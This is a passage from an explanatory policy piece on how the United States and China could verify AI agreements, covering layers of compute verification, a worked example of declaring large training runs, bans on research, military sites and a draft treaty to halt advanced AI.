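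A government that wants to cheat will choose the method its rival is least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false records but find only 20% of hidden data centres, the government will build a hidden data centre, so the real chance of detection is about 20%.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. The layers cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

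The first layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved basic software, which could keep a signed record of every job the chip does. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But researchers keep finding flaws in such features, and neither government would trust chips designed by the other's companies. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips could cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip counters, which record how much computing a chip does, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

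Network taps avoid the need to trust the chips. They sit on the connections inside a data centre and copy a random sample of the traffic, which analysts compare with what the declared job should have produced. Some versions would fit existing data centres, but the most thorough would require companies to redesign the hardware next to the chips. Analysts can't use encrypted traffic unless the company shares the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to establish whether the recording matches the declaration.

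The third layer uses sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals to estimate how hard the chips are working. If the chips have done much more work than the company declared, its records are incomplete. Because sensors can't show whether a declared job was real, inspectors would also re-run parts of it on secure computers. The estimates are imprecise, so this layer suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. Precise monitoring might require making and installing a sensor for every chip, or millions in total.

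Whistleblower programmes need much less preparation. Staff could meet inspectors regularly in private, see parts of their employer's declaration and point out anything false. Many people could do this, since OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. However, a government could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal team. Chinese staff would also need legal permission to talk because of the country's secrecy laws.

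Interviews, the fifth layer, can draw out information that people did not intend to reveal. Inspectors might ask five technicians separately what a group of machines was doing in March and compare the answers. Arms inspectors already use interviews, but they are less reliable when people lie well. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

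National intelligence agencies provide the last layer, through spies, intercepted messages and hacking. They don't need the other country's consent and may find sites that no inspector knows about. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source. If American spies broke into a Chinese data centre to check a declaration, Beijing could also easily mistake this for the kind of attack that the incident channel is meant to help rule out.

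The layers can offset some of one another's weaknesses. Sensors and network taps can monitor older chips that lack good security features, while spies and whistleblowers may reveal buildings that contain no monitoring devices. Evading one layer can also create evidence for another. To falsify a chip's signed records, a government would need engineers to find or create a flaw in the chip, any of whom might become a whistleblower.

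If three layers of verification each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. Real layers don't fail independently. For example, a security service that closely watches a laboratory's staff makes whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying less effective at once. All three will also become less effective if AI systems take over most of a laboratory's work, because fewer people will know what it is doing.

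Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every tactic they identified for circumventing the six verification layers, but this is weak evidence that the layers would stop a determined state. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices, and until they do, Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers.

### Inspectors in place of new technology

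Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace immature technology, so governments might not have to wait for the technology to mature. For example, a chip could in theory prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the response times would show roughly where it was. This requires a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. Inspectors could instead start now by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave.

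Using human inspectors instead of technology works best for counting and locating equipment. Inspectors can't tell what chips are calculating by looking at them, and they can't visit a building that nobody has identified. Relying on people also makes inspections more intrusive, and as the game described earlier showed, the secrets an inspection exposes can cancel out its benefits. The two governments may therefore find this approach the hardest to accept, even though it is the quickest way to start verification.

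Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based verification methods and found that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip counters and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, are among the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they cover only each company's own customers. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to deceive it.

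Ansari recommends that treaties use equipment that reveals tampering instead of equipment that nobody can tamper with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, follows the same principle. A broken seal doesn't prove that a state has diverted nuclear material, but it shows inspectors where to look next.

### An example: declaring large training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold several governments have considered for extra scrutiny. A chip as fast as Nvidia's H100, working at 40% of its top speed, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run at the threshold therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day.

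A Chinese company tells its government that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 150 days, or 3 million chip-days. The government passes on the location, dates, number of chips and total computation in a declaration, along with a digital fingerprint of the finished model. The company keeps the model, its training data and its code, but must make them available for checks on secure computers.

The rule has to define a training run carefully. Otherwise, the company could describe one large run as several small ones, or train the model further after declaring it. It could also distil a stronger model and stay under the threshold.

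**The chip accounts.** The data centre has 50,000 chips, which gives it 18.25 million chip-days a year. The company accounts for them as follows.

| Use | Chip-days in the year |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 3.00 million |
| Answering customers' requests | 11.00 million |
| Smaller experiments | 2.50 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.00 million |
| Unexplained | 0.75 million |

The unexplained time is too short for a second run above the threshold. But a company could hide one by listing it under customer requests, or by combining the time listed for experiments with the unexplained time. Inspectors therefore have to check the other rows as well as the declared run.

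Small amounts of unexplained computing also add up across a country. If 5% of the computing at each of 20 such data centres were unexplained, the total would be about 18 million chip-days, enough for six undeclared runs. Spreading a run over many sites would be difficult, but the two governments would still need to set a national limit on unexplained computing.

At the data centre, inspectors compare the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips with the national register, read the power meters and look for signs of tampering. They then test whether the declared training run produced the declared model.

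During training, the company saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one snapshot to the next, and check whether they get nearly the same result. If the company has falsified 5% of the intervals, and re-running a false one always exposes it, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to produce convincing snapshots for training it never did, and that inspectors would need further tests to detect this.

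The repeat runs take place in a small computing centre that both governments help to secure. The inspecting country supplies and guards the computers, while the host controls the surrounding building, blocks outside communication and searches people as they leave. The inspectors take away little more than a statement of whether the results matched.

If inspectors can confirm only 8 million of the 11 million chip-days listed under customer requests, the unexplained total rises to 3.75 million, enough for a second run above the threshold.

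The company may have hidden a training run, but it may also have lost records or overstated how busy its chips were. Some of the computing may have been for a state agency that the staff cannot lawfully name. An American company with a classified contract could have the same problem.

False alarms are a good reason to begin with a question when an inspection flags a data centre. Suppose 5 of 100 data centres are cheating, and the inspection flags 90% of those and 10% of the compliant ones. It will flag about 14, of which only four or five will be cheating.

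Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. The inspecting government could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the weeks in question and interview the technicians separately. If doubts remained, it could request more intrusive checks on that group of chips, then request a temporary shutdown, and finally impose partial penalties. The agreement should set a deadline for each response so that a company can't use the delay to finish training.

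Investigators would also have to decide whether the company had acted alone. If Beijing had noticed the missing time and reported it first, that would suggest the government was not involved. If it had a duty to report and kept quiet, the government would be under suspicion too.

A neutral agency might get into a Chinese data centre more easily than American officials could, but it would not have access to American intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

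### Bans on research

A ban on research would be much harder to check than a declaration of training runs, because developing new ideas takes far less equipment than training a finished model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with only a handful of advanced chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

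Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a laboratory has to test a new training method with more chips before using it in a frontier model. This makes the testing easier to detect. Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models.

Scher lists 28 methods for monitoring promises about AI, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, international search warrants and sting operations. Inspectors could work permanently inside leading laboratories, much as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only whether the code contained forbidden research, although someone would have to verify that system too.

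Some of these methods would need strict limits. A government that could search researchers' homes and monitor their computers for AI violations could use the same powers against critics. Scher ranks the methods informally and warns that some may prove undesirable.

A ban could still have an effect without reliable verification. Scher guesses that making certain research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level, since most companies and investors avoid breaking the law. Scher calls that figure speculative, and it seems much less relevant to a secret state programme, whose staff would be following orders. Washington and Beijing would fear such a programme most from each other.

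### Secret military sites

The company in the example could probably accept inspectors in its data centre, but an army could train the same model on a military base, where both countries' laws make it easy to keep inspectors out. An AI agreement would need its own rules for military bases.

The simplest rule would exclude military sites from inspection. Both armed forces could accept a list of these closed sites, but a country could cheat by doing a forbidden training run at one of them. Inspectors could reduce this risk by counting the chips that go in. If each country could send 5,000 chips to its closed sites, those chips would need about 19 months to complete a run at the threshold, at the speed assumed above. Faster chips would take less time, and the count is useless if an army has other chips that nobody knows about. The rule also wouldn't stop an army from using a model that a civilian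 company had trained.

Managed access lets inspectors into a site but allows the host to hide what they don't need to see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover sensitive equipment, shut down computers and limit chemical analysis to testing whether a banned substance is present. At a military data centre, officers might escort inspectors to randomly chosen cabinets and let them count the chips without seeing any screens.

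Scher and Thiergart describe another check that could suit such places, in which inspectors limit the speed of the data connections between small groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. The inspectors would need to examine the cables and equipment, but not the code.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of another, which is a discouraging precedent for managed access. Governments may fear a demand for an inspection in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Even the location of a military AI site and the number of chips there might be secret.

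The two governments could also agree on a program that reads the site's records inside a sealed computer and reports only whether the site has stayed within the limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a similar way to audit individual chips. The auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared job, without revealing anything about the job.

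Even answers this short can reveal sensitive information. A rival that knew every hour whether a military data centre was busy might notice a surge before an operation. The host could reduce the risk by reporting only once every few months. A bigger problem is that the sealed computer may receive false records, so inspectors would still need sensors or taps inside the site. A "no" would also require a follow-up request for the access that the host had wanted to avoid giving.

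Closing the sites and counting the chips that enter is the most realistic option for now because it relies mainly on inspections at factories and gates. It could give the other government a rough idea of the largest model an army could train there, though it would not show what the army was doing with its chips. Neither government has offered that much information so far.

### Could anyone verify the Shenzhen understanding?

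Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains no method of verification. AsiaOne reported that the understanding required "other safeguards" besides human involvement but did not say what they were.

The methods for monitoring large training runs would hardly help verify limits on autonomous weapons. Software that selects targets may run on so few chips that neither a chip register nor a power meter would reveal it. The difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may be a single setting, so an army could show an inspector a drone that waits for an officer's approval and remove that step later the same day.

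Records of approval would not be enough to verify compliance either. A log might show that an officer approved 300 targets in an hour, an average of one every 12 seconds. The two governments would have to agree on whether that counts as human involvement before an inspector could say whether an army had complied.

The United States and China could still collect some weaker evidence about each other. Each could publish its rules for approving attacks, describe how it trains officers and invite the other's observers to an exercise. These steps would show what an army says it intends to do, and perhaps that it has practised doing it. A whistleblower might report that soldiers ignored the rules, although few people would risk reporting this in wartime.

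Sealed records could help after a disputed attack. Each army would log every human approval and regularly send the other a digital fingerprint of the log, which reveals nothing about its contents. If one army later accused the other of letting a machine start the attack, the accused army could open the relevant part of its log. The fingerprint would show that nobody had altered the log since, but not that the original entry was true. An army that had broken the promise could also refuse to open its log, so sealed records would be more useful for clearing an honest state than for catching a dishonest one.

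In the strict sense, nobody could verify the Shenzhen understanding. It might still influence how the armed forces write their rules, but each government would have to rely on the other's interest in keeping its own weapons under control.

### A treaty that depends on verification

The most ambitious proposal would have the two countries lead a worldwide halt to the development of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers the danger of human extinction from advanced AI serious enough to justify a halt, possibly for decades.

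The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the threshold in the example above. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems.

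Under the proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could do its own checking. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. The proposal includes a plan to reach the full agreement in stages, because its drafters do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

Belfield's earlier plan for a treaty on chips shows how such stages might work. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a register. They would then record every transfer and audit chips at random, and later add security features to new chips. An international agency would eventually check each country's system, and countries that failed could not import advanced chips. Persuading China to accept that penalty would be hard, because it extends the American export controls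 that China already resents.

Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets through inspections. The limits would also affect far more than a few leading laboratories. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues think the danger justifies the halt, but a government that considers extinction very unlikely would probably disagree.

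As methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a treaty that limits computing power would have to lower its limits, and inspectors would have to watch more places. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden sites to fail first and checks on known data centres to work for longer. Restricting research would slow this improvement, but such restrictions are among the hardest rules to verify. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to give countries time to prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread.

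Open-weight models limit what inspectors can verify, even if they check every training run. One approach Scher and Thiergart describe is to keep a model inside a closely watched data centre, but this works only if nobody has published the model. A treaty could stop companies from training stronger open-weight models, but it could not recall those already released.

Either government could also refuse. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's published version of Xi's remarks there contained no offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres.

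The plan would fail if either the United States or China refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

A pilot would be a much smaller commitment for either leader. Each country could choose one civilian data centre, train an open-weight model there and let the other's inspectors try to confirm what it declares about the training. Since the model would be public, the inspectors could learn few secrets from it. The two governments would also find out how often honest records fail to match, which they would need to know before accusing anyone of cheating.
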